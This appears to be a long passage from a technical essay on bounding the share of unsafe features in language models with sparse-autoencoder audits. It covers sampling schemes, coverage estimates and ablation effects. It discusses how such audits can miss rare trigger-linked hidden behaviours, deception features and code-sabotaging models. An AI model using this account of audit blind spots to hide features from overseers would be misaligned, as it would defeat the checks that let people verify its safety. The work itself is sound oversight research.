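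Rarity does not explain every failure to recover features. In the other version, where all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only three while explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less freedom to find another set of directions that fits the data equally well.

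These percentages do not transfer directly to language models. Shi and colleagues compare the experiment with other synthetic tests and conclude that recovery rates depend on how researchers generate the data, which autoencoder they use and how they match latents to features. The artificial features were independent, whereas features in real text are correlated and nested. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this but expect more realistic data to make the task harder. The best evidence that recovery could be higher is the stability that Peng and colleagues found using TopK, the type of autoencoder that did best in this experiment. Their theory also predicts that dictionaries will recover the most common features first.

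Models that play board games are a middle case, because the rules provide a list of properties that the model ought to represent. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries for a chess model had a coverage score of 0.48 out of 1, while linear probes, simple classifiers each trained to detect one named property, scored 0.98. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the dictionaries had no single latent for much of it. On some strategic concepts the probes did poorly too, which may mean that the model hardly represented them. An auditor who measures coverage needs a check like this to distinguish features missing from the dictionary and features missing from the model.

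Korznikov and colleagues also tested latents whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of these latents predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for latents trained the ordinary way.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the reconstruction error was up to 35% of the variance. The share of variance explained does not measure the share of features recovered, because a few common features can account for most of the variance. In the synthetic test, 71% of the variance was explained, but under 10% of the features were recovered.

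Measuring the effect on the model's predictions has a similar problem. When Bricken and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction from their dictionary of 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. They warn against treating such figures as the fraction of the model explained, because they expect a long tail of features where each further gain takes more latents than the last.

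The part left over can still matter. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a concept's representation into a small component, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small component for that of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The experiment did not test whether sparse autoencoders miss such components, but it shows that a small share of the variance can account for a large share of the effect.

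Training does not always add a missing feature to the dictionary. Dorrell shows that a feature can stay in the error indefinitely if it varies freely whether or not the existing latents fire, and that a stronger penalty allows more to remain there. A rare dangerous feature unrelated to common topics might stay out of the dictionary for this reason.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

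Two dictionaries trained on the same activations with the same settings can differ because they started from different random values. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained such pairs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 4,096 latents per dictionary. They matched the latents one to one and found an average cosine similarity of 0.81. The firing patterns agreed less well. Of the latents that fired on a token in either dictionary, about 40% fired in both. A modified design raised this to 63%. Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct the activations equally well and still activate different latents on the same inputs.

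The number of latents that carry over from one training run to others varies greatly with the setting. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 640 latents from five training runs in each of three image-model settings. The number that carried over to all four other runs was 50 in one setting, 211 in another and 368 in the third. These latents usually reconstructed more of the variance than random sets of the same size.

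*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) is more reassuring about the rest. In several models and types of autoencoder, latents that recurred between runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that did not recur had weak effects individually, and most of them fired rarely, on surface details of the text. As a group, though, they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided that region into latents differently.

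In an audit, a bound of 0.30% therefore applies only to the dictionary from one training run. Another run could have more unsafe latents, or could spread the same unsafe region over latents that are harder to recognise. A developer could also train several dictionaries and report only the one with the cleanest sample, so auditors should choose the run before they draw the sample.

### From latents to the model's features

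These gaps limit what a bound on latents implies about the model. Let $c$ be coverage, the fraction of the model's features that the dictionary captures, and let $p$ be the upper bound on the unsafe fraction of latents. Assume that every captured feature has exactly one latent and every latent stands for exactly one feature. Then at most a fraction $p$ of the captured features is unsafe. The sample contains no information about the remaining $1-c$, so in the worst case they are all unsafe, and the unsafe share of the model's features can be as high as

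$$cp+(1-c)$$

For a clean sample of 1,000 latents, $p$ is 0.30%, which gives:

| Coverage | Upper limit on the unsafe share of model features |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 10.3% |
| 60% | 40.2% |
| 43% | 57.1% |
| 9% | 91.0% |

The 60% in the table is for London boroughs, and the 43% and 9% come from the synthetic test. None of them is an estimate for a whole language model. But unless coverage is nearly complete, the limit depends almost entirely on the missing features. If inspectors read every latent and found them all safe, $p$ would be zero, but the limit would still be $1-c$. To lower the limit to 1% with a clean sample of 1,000, they would need coverage of at least 99.3%.

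The missing features are unlikely to all be unsafe. If a fraction $q$ of them is, the unsafe share of all features is at most $cp+(1-c)q$. With coverage $c$ of 60%, and $q$ ten times the bound $p$ for captured features, this comes to 1.4%. An audit could publish the result for several values of $q$, but the sample can't be used to choose between them. $q$ would equal the unsafe fraction of the captured features if features were missing at random, but rare features are missing far more often, and they may be more or less dangerous than common ones.

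The one-to-one assumption is also doubtful. Suppose a dictionary captures 1,000 features, ten of them unsafe. Each unsafe feature has one latent and each safe feature has ten. The dictionary then has 9,910 latents, and about 0.1% of them are unsafe, although the unsafe share of the captured features is 1%. In general, if safe features have up to $s$ latents each and every unsafe feature has at least one, the unsafe share of captured features can be as high as

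$$\frac{sp}{sp+1-p}$$

If $p$ is 0.30% and $s$ is 11, the number of San Francisco latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, this is 3.2%. An auditor would use this figure in place of $p$ in the formula for the whole model.

One latent can also combine several features. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues found one that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their largest dictionary had separate latents for these meanings. If a small dictionary merged a dangerous feature with two harmless ones, inspectors might judge the latent by its harmless examples, label it safe and miss the dangerous feature.

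### Estimating the unseen from two dictionaries

Auditors could try to estimate coverage by applying the ecologists' two-catch method to a pair of dictionaries. Suppose the model has $N$ features, the dictionaries capture $n_1$ and $n_2$ of them, and $m$ appear in both. If the two captures are independent and every feature is equally easy to capture, the first dictionary should contain the same fraction of the second dictionary's features as it does of all features. So $m/n_2$ should be close to $n_1/N$, and

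$$N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

For example, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on different collections of text. Depending on the pair, 26 to 59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in the other. At 59%, about 9,670 latents match, and the formula gives roughly 27,800 features in all. At 26%, it gives about 63,000. The estimated coverage of each dictionary equals the matching fraction.

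These totals are probably too low. Larger dictionaries of 131,072 latents, trained on the same models, kept adding specific features to the general ones. One dictionary of that size would contain more than 63,000 features unless more than half its latents are dead or redundant.

Unequal ease of discovery explains an error in this direction. Imagine a model with a million features. Each of 100,000 common ones has a 90% chance of entering a dictionary, and each of 900,000 rare ones has a 1% chance. Two independent training runs would capture about 99,000 features each, 90,000 common and 9,000 rare. They would share about 81,000 common features but only 90 rare ones. The formula gives

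$$\frac{99{,}000\times 99{,}000}{81{,}090}\approx 121{,}000$$

which is about an eighth of the true number. The estimated coverage is 82%, while the true coverage is 9.9%. After a clean sample of 1,000 latents, auditors who trusted the estimate would put the limit on unsafe features at 18%, when the correct worst case is 90%.

The common features cause the error because both runs find them, and this makes the overlap look like evidence that little is missing. If feature $i$ enters each dictionary with probability $q_i$, the formula tends towards

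$$\frac{\left(\sum q_i\right)^2}{\sum q_i^2}$$

This is never more than $N$ and equals $N$ only if all the probabilities are the same. A feature that neither run could learn has a probability of zero and does not affect the result. The bias is dangerous for a safety audit because underestimating $N$ makes coverage look too high.

Instability between runs can cause the opposite error. Suppose a model has only 99,000 features and both dictionaries represent all of them, but they divide some regions differently, so only 81,090 latents match. The formula again gives 121,000, although neither dictionary is missing any features. Auditors would see the same numbers whether true coverage was 100% or 9.9%.

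The estimate of $N$ also depends on the rule for matching latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs latents one to one and counts a pair as shared only if the two latents have a cosine similarity above 0.7 both in the weights that make them fire and in the directions they write. Both comparisons must also lead to the same pairing. A looser rule that compares only the directions would accept more pairs and give a lower estimate.

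The overlap between runs is still worth publishing because it measures how much a bound depends on one training run. A better way to estimate coverage is to list concepts that the model demonstrably knows, including dangerous ones, and count how many have latents, although this covers only the concepts auditors can name.

### Features that never occur in the training data

A dictionary can learn a feature only if that feature is active somewhere in its training data. This is a serious problem for the features that matter most to safety, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, because a well-behaved model should almost never activate them in ordinary use. Under Roger Grosse's sketch of a safety case, a model would be withdrawn if such features fired more than a handful of times. A dictionary trained on ordinary text or conversations will therefore have few or no examples from which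 to learn these features.

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text that included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Even so, one latent that fired on dialogue and assistants in ordinary text also fired reliably on Claude's conversations, and others responded to images. But these concepts are common in ordinary text, so these results are weak evidence that the dictionaries would represent a plan the model would form only in rare circumstances.

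A latent can also change its meaning on new data. Dorrell took a GPT-2 dictionary trained on web text and ran it on other kinds of text. One latent fired on islands and beaches in web text, but inside nested indentation in computer code. Inspectors who had judged it only from web text would have mislabeled it for an audit of a coding assistant.

One remedy is to train the dictionary on transcripts of harmful behaviour written by people or other models. If a behaviour appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, the frequency threshold implies that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to have an even chance of learning it. If researchers enriched the data until the behaviour appeared once in a million tokens, a million might be enough. But a model reading about a harmful plan may not activate the same features as one carrying out its own.

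Researchers could instead train the dictionary on the model before safety training, when it may behave badly more often, and then apply the dictionary to the finished model. They could also prompt the finished model to misbehave. This will not work for the worst behaviours if the model is as safe as its developers want, because it should refuse to attempt a catastrophe even when told to. Steering the model into misbehaviour might get round the refusal, but it is unclear whether features learned from a steered model would apply to the same model without steering.

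The problem is easier for features that are dangerous only in some contexts. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman or a party game such as Mafia. A dictionary could learn a deception feature from these cases, and the feature might then fire when the model assures a user that sabotaged code is safe. Researchers would have to test whether it does, and could use models deliberately trained to sabotage code, as long as neither those models nor their outputs had contributed to the dictionary's training data.

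Enriching the data also changes the population from which inspectors sample. A dictionary trained on many harmful transcripts will have more latents for harmful subjects, as the Safe-SAIL dictionaries probably do, and that alone will raise its prevalence of unsafe latents. The bounds from an enriched and an ordinary dictionary apply to different populations, so an auditor who uses both dictionaries should report them separately. The enriched dictionary is the better place to look for dangerous features, even though its bound will probably be higher.

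## Weighting features by how often they fire

Counting every latent equally gives a latent that fires in every sentence the same weight as one that fires once in ten million tokens. It also makes the result depend on how many dead latents a dictionary has and how finely it divides concepts. An auditor who cares about the model in use might prefer to count firings and measure what share of all latent firings on a stated set of text come from unsafe latents.

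### The share of firings

Let $a_i$ be the activation frequency of latent $i$, the fraction of tokens in the text on which it fires. Adding up the frequencies of all the latents gives $L$, the average number active on a token. The firing-weighted share of unsafe latents is then

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{unsafe}}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}=\frac{\text{unsafe firings per token}}{L}$$

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, with 50 active on an average token. If 100 latents are unsafe and each fires on one token in 10,000, their prevalence is 1% but their share of firings is 0.02%. If one of the 100 instead fires on half of all tokens, their prevalence is still 1%, but their share of firings rises to about 1%.

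An unsafe firing here means only that a latent judged unsafe has fired. For example, a deception latent judged unsafe under a topic criterion adds to the share whenever it fires on a spy novel.

Dead latents have a frequency of zero on the text, so adding millions of them leaves $S$ unchanged. Splitting a latent also leaves $S$ unchanged if the new latents divide the old one's firings between them. For example, a token that used to activate a single base64 latent usually activates either the letter latent or the digit latent, but not both.

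The share does change when the new latents fire together. If a dictionary gains a duplicate of every unsafe latent, unsafe firings double. Absorption can reduce unsafe firings, because a general unsafe latent no longer fires on the tokens where a specific latent replaces it.

The share also depends on how many latents the dictionary activates per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) treats this number and the total number of latents as separate settings. If a developer retrains a dictionary with 200 latents active per token instead of 50, and all the additional firings are safe, $S$ falls to a quarter of its former value. Auditors should therefore publish the number of unsafe firings per token alongside the share, since extra safe firings do not change that number.

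### Drawing latents in proportion to their firings

To estimate $S$, inspectors need to draw uniformly from all pairs of a token and a latent active on it. A latent that fires on 1,000 tokens appears in 1,000 pairs, so it is 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as a latent that fires once. With 300 latents active per token, ten million tokens give three billion pairs. Inspectors can avoid storing them all by running the text through the model once, counting each latent's firings, and then drawing latents with probabilities proportional to the counts.

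It also helps to draw one of the latent's firings at random and read the passage around it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a latent in Llama 3.1 that was automatically labelled "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". Another latent, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires strongly on camera exposure settings. Random firings include such cases about as often as they occur in the text, whereas the strongest activations might not include them.

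A tempting shortcut is to pick a random token and then pick one of its active latents. If token $t$ has $k_t$ active latents and the text has $T$ tokens, the chance of selecting latent $i$ this way is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\ i\ \text{fires on}\ t}\frac{1}{k_t}$$

Drawing a random token and then a random latent active on it selects every latent in proportion to its activation frequency only if all tokens have the same number of active latents. TopK autoencoders fix that number, but in most other types it varies. Suppose half of the tokens have 100 active latents and the other half have 500, and the only unsafe latent fires on every token in the second half and nowhere else. An average token has 300 firings, of which the unsafe latent contributes 0.5, or 0.17%. This shortcut would select it in only 0.10% of draws, so a bound based on the shortcut would be too low.

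The numbers can vary far more than this. In a replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda found that more than half the latents in an autoencoder formed a cluster that fired very rarely, and that 95% of the latents in that cluster fired on a single input. The shortcut would give each latent active on that input a tiny chance of being selected.

Survey statisticians solved the same problem for households, schools and towns of different sizes. Montaquila and Kalton's *Sampling from Finite Populations* describes choosing clusters with probability proportional to their size and then taking the same number of people from each, which gives every person an equal chance of selection. With tokens as the clusters, inspectors can pick each token with probability proportional to $k_t$ and then choose one of its active latents at random. Alternatively, they can pick a token uniformly,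 keep it with probability $k_t$ divided by the largest $k_t$ in the text, and start again if they reject it.

### What a clean sample allows

If inspectors make $n$ independent draws, with repeats allowed, the probability that none selects an unsafe latent is $(1-S)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the same formula as for prevalence:

$$S_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean draws, at most 0.30% of firings belong to unsafe latents, at 95% confidence. With 300 latents active per token, roughly the number in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, this bound allows 0.9 unsafe firings per token on average, or about 450 in a 500-token answer. One latent that fires on 90% of tokens would reach this limit, and so would nine million latents that each fire once in ten million tokens.

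To show that unsafe latents fire less than once per 1,000 tokens on average, inspectors would need about 900,000 clean draws. They would have fewer latents to read, because frequent ones would be drawn many times and need only one judgement. Each repeat would still count towards $n$ when calculating the bound, because the formula describes a sample that includes repeats.

This method is much better than uniform sampling at finding an unsafe latent that fires often. Suppose a latent like OpenAI's toxic persona fires on a tenth of all tokens after a model becomes misaligned, in a dictionary where 300 latents are active per token. A firing-weighted sample of 1,000 latents has a 28% chance of including it, compared with 0.05% for a uniform sample of the same size from OpenAI's dictionary.

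This improvement comes with worse coverage of rare latents. In a dictionary with 12 million live latents and 300 active per token, the average latent fires once in 40,000 tokens. A latent that fires at that rate is equally likely to be drawn under weighted and uniform sampling. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens has a one in three billion chance per weighted draw, compared with one in 12 million under uniform sampling, so it is 250 times less likely to be drawn. Inspectors would need about nine billion weighted draws for a 95% chance of including it.

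Whether that is acceptable depends on what the latent does. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day would activate it about 100,000 times a day. An auditor might reasonably ignore it if it only adds a hostile tone to a few words, but its low frequency is no reassurance if it responds to a trigger phrase for a hidden behaviour.

### What fills a firing-weighted sample

Latents that fire on a large fraction of tokens may make up much of a firing-weighted sample. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how confident the model is in its next word. In one layer, seven latents each promote or suppress words that begin with a particular letter, such as R or M. Each fires on 11 to 16%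 of tokens, so together they fire about once per token. If 100 latents were active per token, these seven would receive about 1% of the draws.

The frequent latents seem to represent something in the model and are not merely training errors, so auditors cannot simply drop them from the sample. Sun and colleagues removed the directions these latents occupied from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the result, which learned almost no frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents did not have this effect.

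However, many frequent latents are hard to judge, and some appear to take their meaning from the passage they are in. One pair of opposing latents seemed to distinguish casino facts from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model which latent of the pair each continuation matched. For the 11 best-performing pairs, the judge rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when it had examples from the same text, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

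An inspector who reads a few unrelated passages could easily fail to explain a latent like this. If 100 of 1,000 firing-weighted draws select latents that nobody can explain, and the other 900 select safe ones, the worst-case bound is about 12% of firings instead of 0.30%. The unexplained draws may involve only a few dozen different latents, so studying each one closely could lower the bound with little effort.

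Rare latents might seem less important if most of them were noise. Bricken and colleagues saw some evidence for this in their small model. In one dictionary, the latents formed two groups, with frequencies around one in 100,000 and one in ten million. They report anecdotally that almost all latents in the more frequent groups of their dictionaries were interpretable, while almost none in the very rare groups were. They considered the very rare groups an artefact of training.

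The pattern does not seem general. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a latent fired and how interpretable it was. One of the clearest latents in that model, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, so a latent for a rare danger could also be precise.

### The same model on different text

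How often a latent fires depends on the text as well as the model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data, but 81% of the tokens on which one of their latents fires. If this latent kept firing at the same rate on Arabic tokens, it would fire about 620 times as often on text written entirely in Arabic script as it does on the training data. Anyone reporting a firing-weighted bound therefore has to state which text it applies to, just as they have to state which dictionary a prevalence bound applies to.

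The text used to train a dictionary is convenient for measuring how often features fire, but users may send the model quite different text. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet innocuous questions about itself and left out features that also fired strongly on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. The researchers warn that this does not imply malicious goals, and that the model might use a feature about harmful AI to explain that it has been trained to be harmless. But if an audit counted that feature as unsafe, the share of unsafe firings would be higher in conversations about the model than in conversations about cooking.

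Auditors should sample from randomly selected real conversations to support a claim about ordinary use, and from adversarial prompts, which people write to make the model misbehave, to support a claim about attacks. Mixing the two can hide unsafe latents that fire mostly on adversarial prompts. Suppose that 1% of traffic is adversarial and that unsafe latents account for 5% of firings there, compared with 0.01% elsewhere. If the number of active latents per token is similar in both, unsafe latents account for about 0.06% of all firings. A firing-weighted sample of 1,000 from all traffic then has a 55% chance of containing no unsafe latents, while the same size sample from adversarial traffic would almost certainly contain about 50 unsafe draws.

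Even a separate bound for adversarial prompts covers only prompts like those in the test. An attacker can keep changing a prompt until the right latent fires, so the attacker's prompts are not a random sample. *ContextBench* (2025) benchmarks methods for modifying a text so that it activates a chosen latent. A latent that never fires in a million ordinary conversations could fire on most tokens of a prompt designed for it.

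Auditors might also count firings separately for tokens the model reads and tokens it writes. A latent for scam emails should fire when a user pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine. It would be more worrying if the same latent fired throughout the model's reply, and a combined count would hide the difference.

The number of conversations matters as well as the number of draws. If inspectors take 1,000 draws from only ten conversations, the formula gives a valid bound for those ten but little information about the rest of the traffic, because the firings in each conversation cluster around similar subjects. To bound the share for all traffic, inspectors can take each draw from a fresh conversation, choosing conversations in proportion to their total number of firings.

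### Recovering the plain fraction

A sample drawn in proportion to frequency can still be used to estimate the fraction of latents that are unsafe. Hansen and Hurwitz published the method in 1943 for draws with replacement. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single draw selects latent $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the latent is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The estimated number of unsafe latents is

$$\hat{D}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{draws}}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

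The estimate weights each draw by the inverse of its selection probability. A latent with ten times the usual chance of selection turns up ten times as often, so it gets a tenth of the weight. If latent $i$ has selection probability $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, then drawing it contributes $y_i/p_i$. The average contribution of a draw is $\sum_i p_i\times y_i/p_i$. The probabilities cancel, leaving $\sum_i y_i$, the true number of unsafe latents. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any selection probabilities, as long as every latent has some chance of selection.

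Horvitz and Thompson extended the idea in 1952 to samples drawn without replacement. Their estimator counts each sampled latent once and divides by $\pi_i$, the chance that it enters the sample at all. For $n$ independent draws, with repeated latents counted only once, this chance is $1-(1-p_i)^n$.

For firing-weighted draws, $p_i$ is $a_i/L$. The estimate of the unsafe fraction of $N$ latents weights each draw by $L/(Na_i)$, the average activation frequency in the dictionary divided by the frequency of the latent drawn. In the dictionary with 12 million live latents, an unsafe latent that fires once in 4,000 tokens gets a weight of 0.1. If it is the only unsafe one in 1,000 draws, the estimated prevalence is 0.01%. If the only unsafe latent instead fires once in ten million tokens, its weight is 250 and the estimate is 25%.

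Both figures come from an unbiased method, but the second is useless. Most samples would contain no very rare unsafe latents and give an estimate too low, while an occasional sample would give one far too high. *Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, points out that probabilities suited to one quantity may be very unsuitable for another. Sampling in proportion to frequency works well for estimating total firings but poorly for estimating the number of latents.

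Bricken and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored explanations. Each latent fired more often in their test passages than in ordinary text, so they reweighted the passages to match ordinary text. Most latents fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to passages where the latent did not fire. An explanation could then score well by predicting that the latent would almost never fire.

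If the sample is clean, every $y_i$ is zero, so the estimated number of unsafe latents and its estimated margin of error are both zero. Auditors can still get an upper bound by calculating how many unsafe latents would fit within the allowed firings. After 1,000 clean draws, the allowance is 0.9 firings per token. If nine million latents each fire only once in ten million tokens, all of them would fit, which is 75% of the dictionary. Auditors who know the actual frequencies can get an exact figure by adding them up, starting with the rarest latent, until the total reaches 0.9.

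A uniform sample is no better at bounding firings. If 1,000 uniform draws include no unsafe latents, up to 36,000 latents may still be unsafe. If each of those fired once in 1,000 tokens, they would produce 36 unsafe firings per token, or 12% of all firings.

The simplest solution is to draw two samples, one uniform and one weighted by firing frequency, and publish a bound from each. If each sample has 1,000 latents and none are unsafe, the upper limit is 0.30% for both the share of latents that are unsafe and the share of firings that come from unsafe latents. For both limits to hold together at 95% confidence, each rises to 0.37%. Latents that never fire in the chosen text can enter only the uniform sample, and only if the sampling frame comes from a longer test.

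### Sampling by frequency band

Stratified sampling is a more flexible compromise. Inspectors divide the latents into bands by activation frequency, choose how many to read from each band, and draw that number uniformly at random. They can then read far more rare latents than a firing-weighted sample would contain, without neglecting the common ones.

The table divides the 12 million live latents into three invented bands, with 300 firings per token across all three. It shows how many of 3,000 inspections each band would get on average under uniform sampling and firing-weighted sampling, and under a stratified plan that gives each band 1,000.

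| How often the latent fires | Latents | Firings per token | Uniform | Firing-weighted | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 tokens | 60,000 | 240 | 15 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| Between these limits | 3,940,000 | 58 | 985 | 580 | 1,000 |
| Less than once in a million tokens | 8,000,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 |

The uniform sample contains very few latents from the common band. If fifteen inspections there found nothing unsafe, up to 18% of the band, or about 11,000 latents, could still be unsafe. At the band's average frequency, these would produce 43 firings per token. With 1,000 clean inspections, the limit falls to 180 latents and 0.7 firings per token. In the rare band, the stratified sample gives a limit of 24,000 unsafe latents, while the firing-weighted sample would contain only about 20 latents from the band.

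If the stratified sample contains unsafe latents, auditors have to weight the bands by their size. Suppose they find none in the common band, two in the middle band and five in the rare band. The estimated numbers of unsafe latents in the full bands are then 0, 7,880 and 40,000, for an overall prevalence of 0.40%. Dividing seven by the 3,000 sampled latents would give 0.23%, because it doesn't account for the rare band containing two-thirds of all latents. If the unsafe latents fire as often as others in their bands, they produce about 0.13 firings per token, or 0.04% of all firings.

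Stratification gives a looser bound if the audit needs only one figure for the whole dictionary. If all 3,000 inspections find nothing unsafe, the stratified sample bounds the overall prevalence at 0.20%, since all the unsafe latents might be in the rare band. A uniform sample of 3,000 would give 0.10%.

Inspectors can improve on sampling for common latents by reading all of them. Montaquila and Kalton note that business surveys sample large firms more heavily and sometimes include all of the largest. Inspectors can do the same with a dictionary because only a limited number of latents can fire often. If an average of 300 latents fire per token, at most 3,000 can fire on at least a tenth of tokens, and at most 30,000 on at least a hundredth. Reading every latent in the top band eliminates sampling error in that band.

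Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing the remaining inspections among bands, gives more of the sample to bands that are large or whose members are expected to vary more. If unsafe latents are uncommon everywhere but more common among those that rarely fire, the rule favours the rare band. However, a rare latent may take more work to inspect, because finding enough examples of its firing can require a great deal of text. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) gives a way to choose the selection probabilities that minimise error for a fixed budget.

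Existing studies sort latents by frequency, though for other purposes. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* drew 50 latents from each of three frequency bands. *ContextBench* sorts its 205 hand-picked latents into three bands, with different limits for its two families of dictionaries to account for their size. It excludes latents that fire on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than one in 100,000, because their results could be hard to interpret. A safety audit would have to keep both groups, since the most active unsafe latents could be in the first and a rare trigger in the second.

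### Counting stronger firings more

Weighting by frequency counts a weak firing the same as a strong one, though weak firings are often less meaningful. Arabic script made up only 25% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent was barely active, compared with 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. When they weighted the firings by strength, most of the total came from Arabic text.

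An audit could weight unsafe firings the same way. Inspectors would draw token-latent pairs with probability proportional to activation strength, and $n$ clean draws would bound the unsafe share of total strength at about $3/n$. The strengths need a common scale, because an autoencoder can halve a latent's activation and double the length of its direction without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by the length of the latent's direction.

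Squaring the strengths can also reduce the effect of absorption. In the "dog" and "labrador" example, the squared strengths add up to 2 with or without absorption, although absorption halves the number of firings. The unsafe share can still change if inspectors judge the combined latent differently.

Strong activation does not guarantee a strong effect. Sun and colleagues describe a part of the activation space that accounts for much of the activations' length but has little direct effect on the next word. They found latents that largely align with it, most of which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Removing some of these latents changed the model's confidence considerably, while removing others barely changed it.

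## Weighting features by their effect on the output

A latent can fire often or strongly without affecting the output, so an auditor might instead weight each latent by its causal importance, meaning how much removing or altering it changes the output. That amount depends on the inputs and on how the auditor measures the change, so an audit has to state both.

### Activity and influence

Templeton and colleagues tested a model on a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played. They measured how much each latent pushed the model towards the correct answer, Sacramento, over Albany, its most likely wrong answer. Ranking latents by attribution, or estimated effect, found eight of the ten whose removal mattered most, while ranking them by activity found only three. The five latents whose removal mattered most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los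 Angeles Lakers. Of these, the California latent ranked only 97th by activity on the prompt and the Los Angeles latent 162nd.

A latent's influence also changed with the question. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects. Those for California and Los Angeles had little effect, because the answer no longer depended on the state.

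Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, partly because when they replaced Albany with other words, they sometimes found latents related to trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, the most influential latents mainly reflected the words of the prompt or answer.

### Removing a latent

The most direct measure is ablation, which removes a latent and runs the rest of the model again. Let $M(x)$ be a number that summarises the output when the activations at the dictionary's layer are $x$, such as the log-odds of one answer over another. The effect of latent $i$ is

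$$\Delta_i(x)=M(x)-M\big(x-f_i(x)\,d_i\big)$$

Ablating a latent leaves everything else in $x$ the same, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Ablation is slow because the model has to run again for each active latent on each token. With 300 active latents per token, a 500-token text needs 150,000 extra runs.

Researchers can remove a latent by setting it to zero, to its average value, or to its value on another prompt, and the measured importance depends on the choice. Zero is an unusual value for a latent that fires on nearly every token, so some of the measured effect may come from putting the model in a state it never normally reaches. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing a component with the constant that least harms the model's performance. The remaining harm is then more likely to come from losing the component's information.

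The choice of $M$ matters too, because averaging over the whole vocabulary could make a strong effect on a few dangerous words look small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports an experiment that removed latents from GPT-2 one at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token, at 16 token positions starting at the removal. By the paper's measure, removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of these scores, compared with 60% for removing one entry in the activation list.

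### Why effects need not add up

Ablating one latent at a time can understate its role when other latents have the same effect. For example, if two latents each raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by 4, and the log-odds would be −2 without them, the probability of the harmful answer is 99.8% when both are active. Removing either one lowers it to 88.1%, a drop of 11.7 percentage points, while removing both lowers it to 11.9%, a drop of 88 points. The two individual drops add up to only about 23 points.

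This problem is more likely in a large dictionary, where a dangerous concept may have several similar latents. Each could look unimportant because the others remain when the auditor removes it.

Adding up the effects of individual latents can also overstate their combined effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), which splits a small model's weights into parts, points out that two parts may push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. If the log-odds of an answer are zero, and one latent contributes +4 and another −4, removing either moves the answer's probability by 48 percentage points. The sizes of the two effects sum to 96 points, although removing both latents has no effect.

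The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives effects that do add up. It averages the effect of removing a latent over every order in which an auditor could remove all the latents. In the example of the two harmful latents, each has an effect of 11.7 points if removed first and 76.2 if removed second, so each gets 43.9, and together they account for the full 88. But 300 latents have too many orders to try, so the auditor would have to average over a random sample of orders, each requiring up to 300 runs of the model.

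A simpler check is to remove, all at once, the latents that inspectors have judged unsafe. This measures their joint effect directly, but not the effect of unsafe latents that nobody has found.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution estimates the effect of every latent from one forward run of the model and one backward run, which calculates gradients. The gradient $\nabla_x M$ gives the rate at which the output measure changes as each number in $x$ changes. Multiplying a latent's activation by the gradient along its direction gives

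$$A_i(x)=f_i(x)\;d_i\cdot\nabla_x M(x)$$

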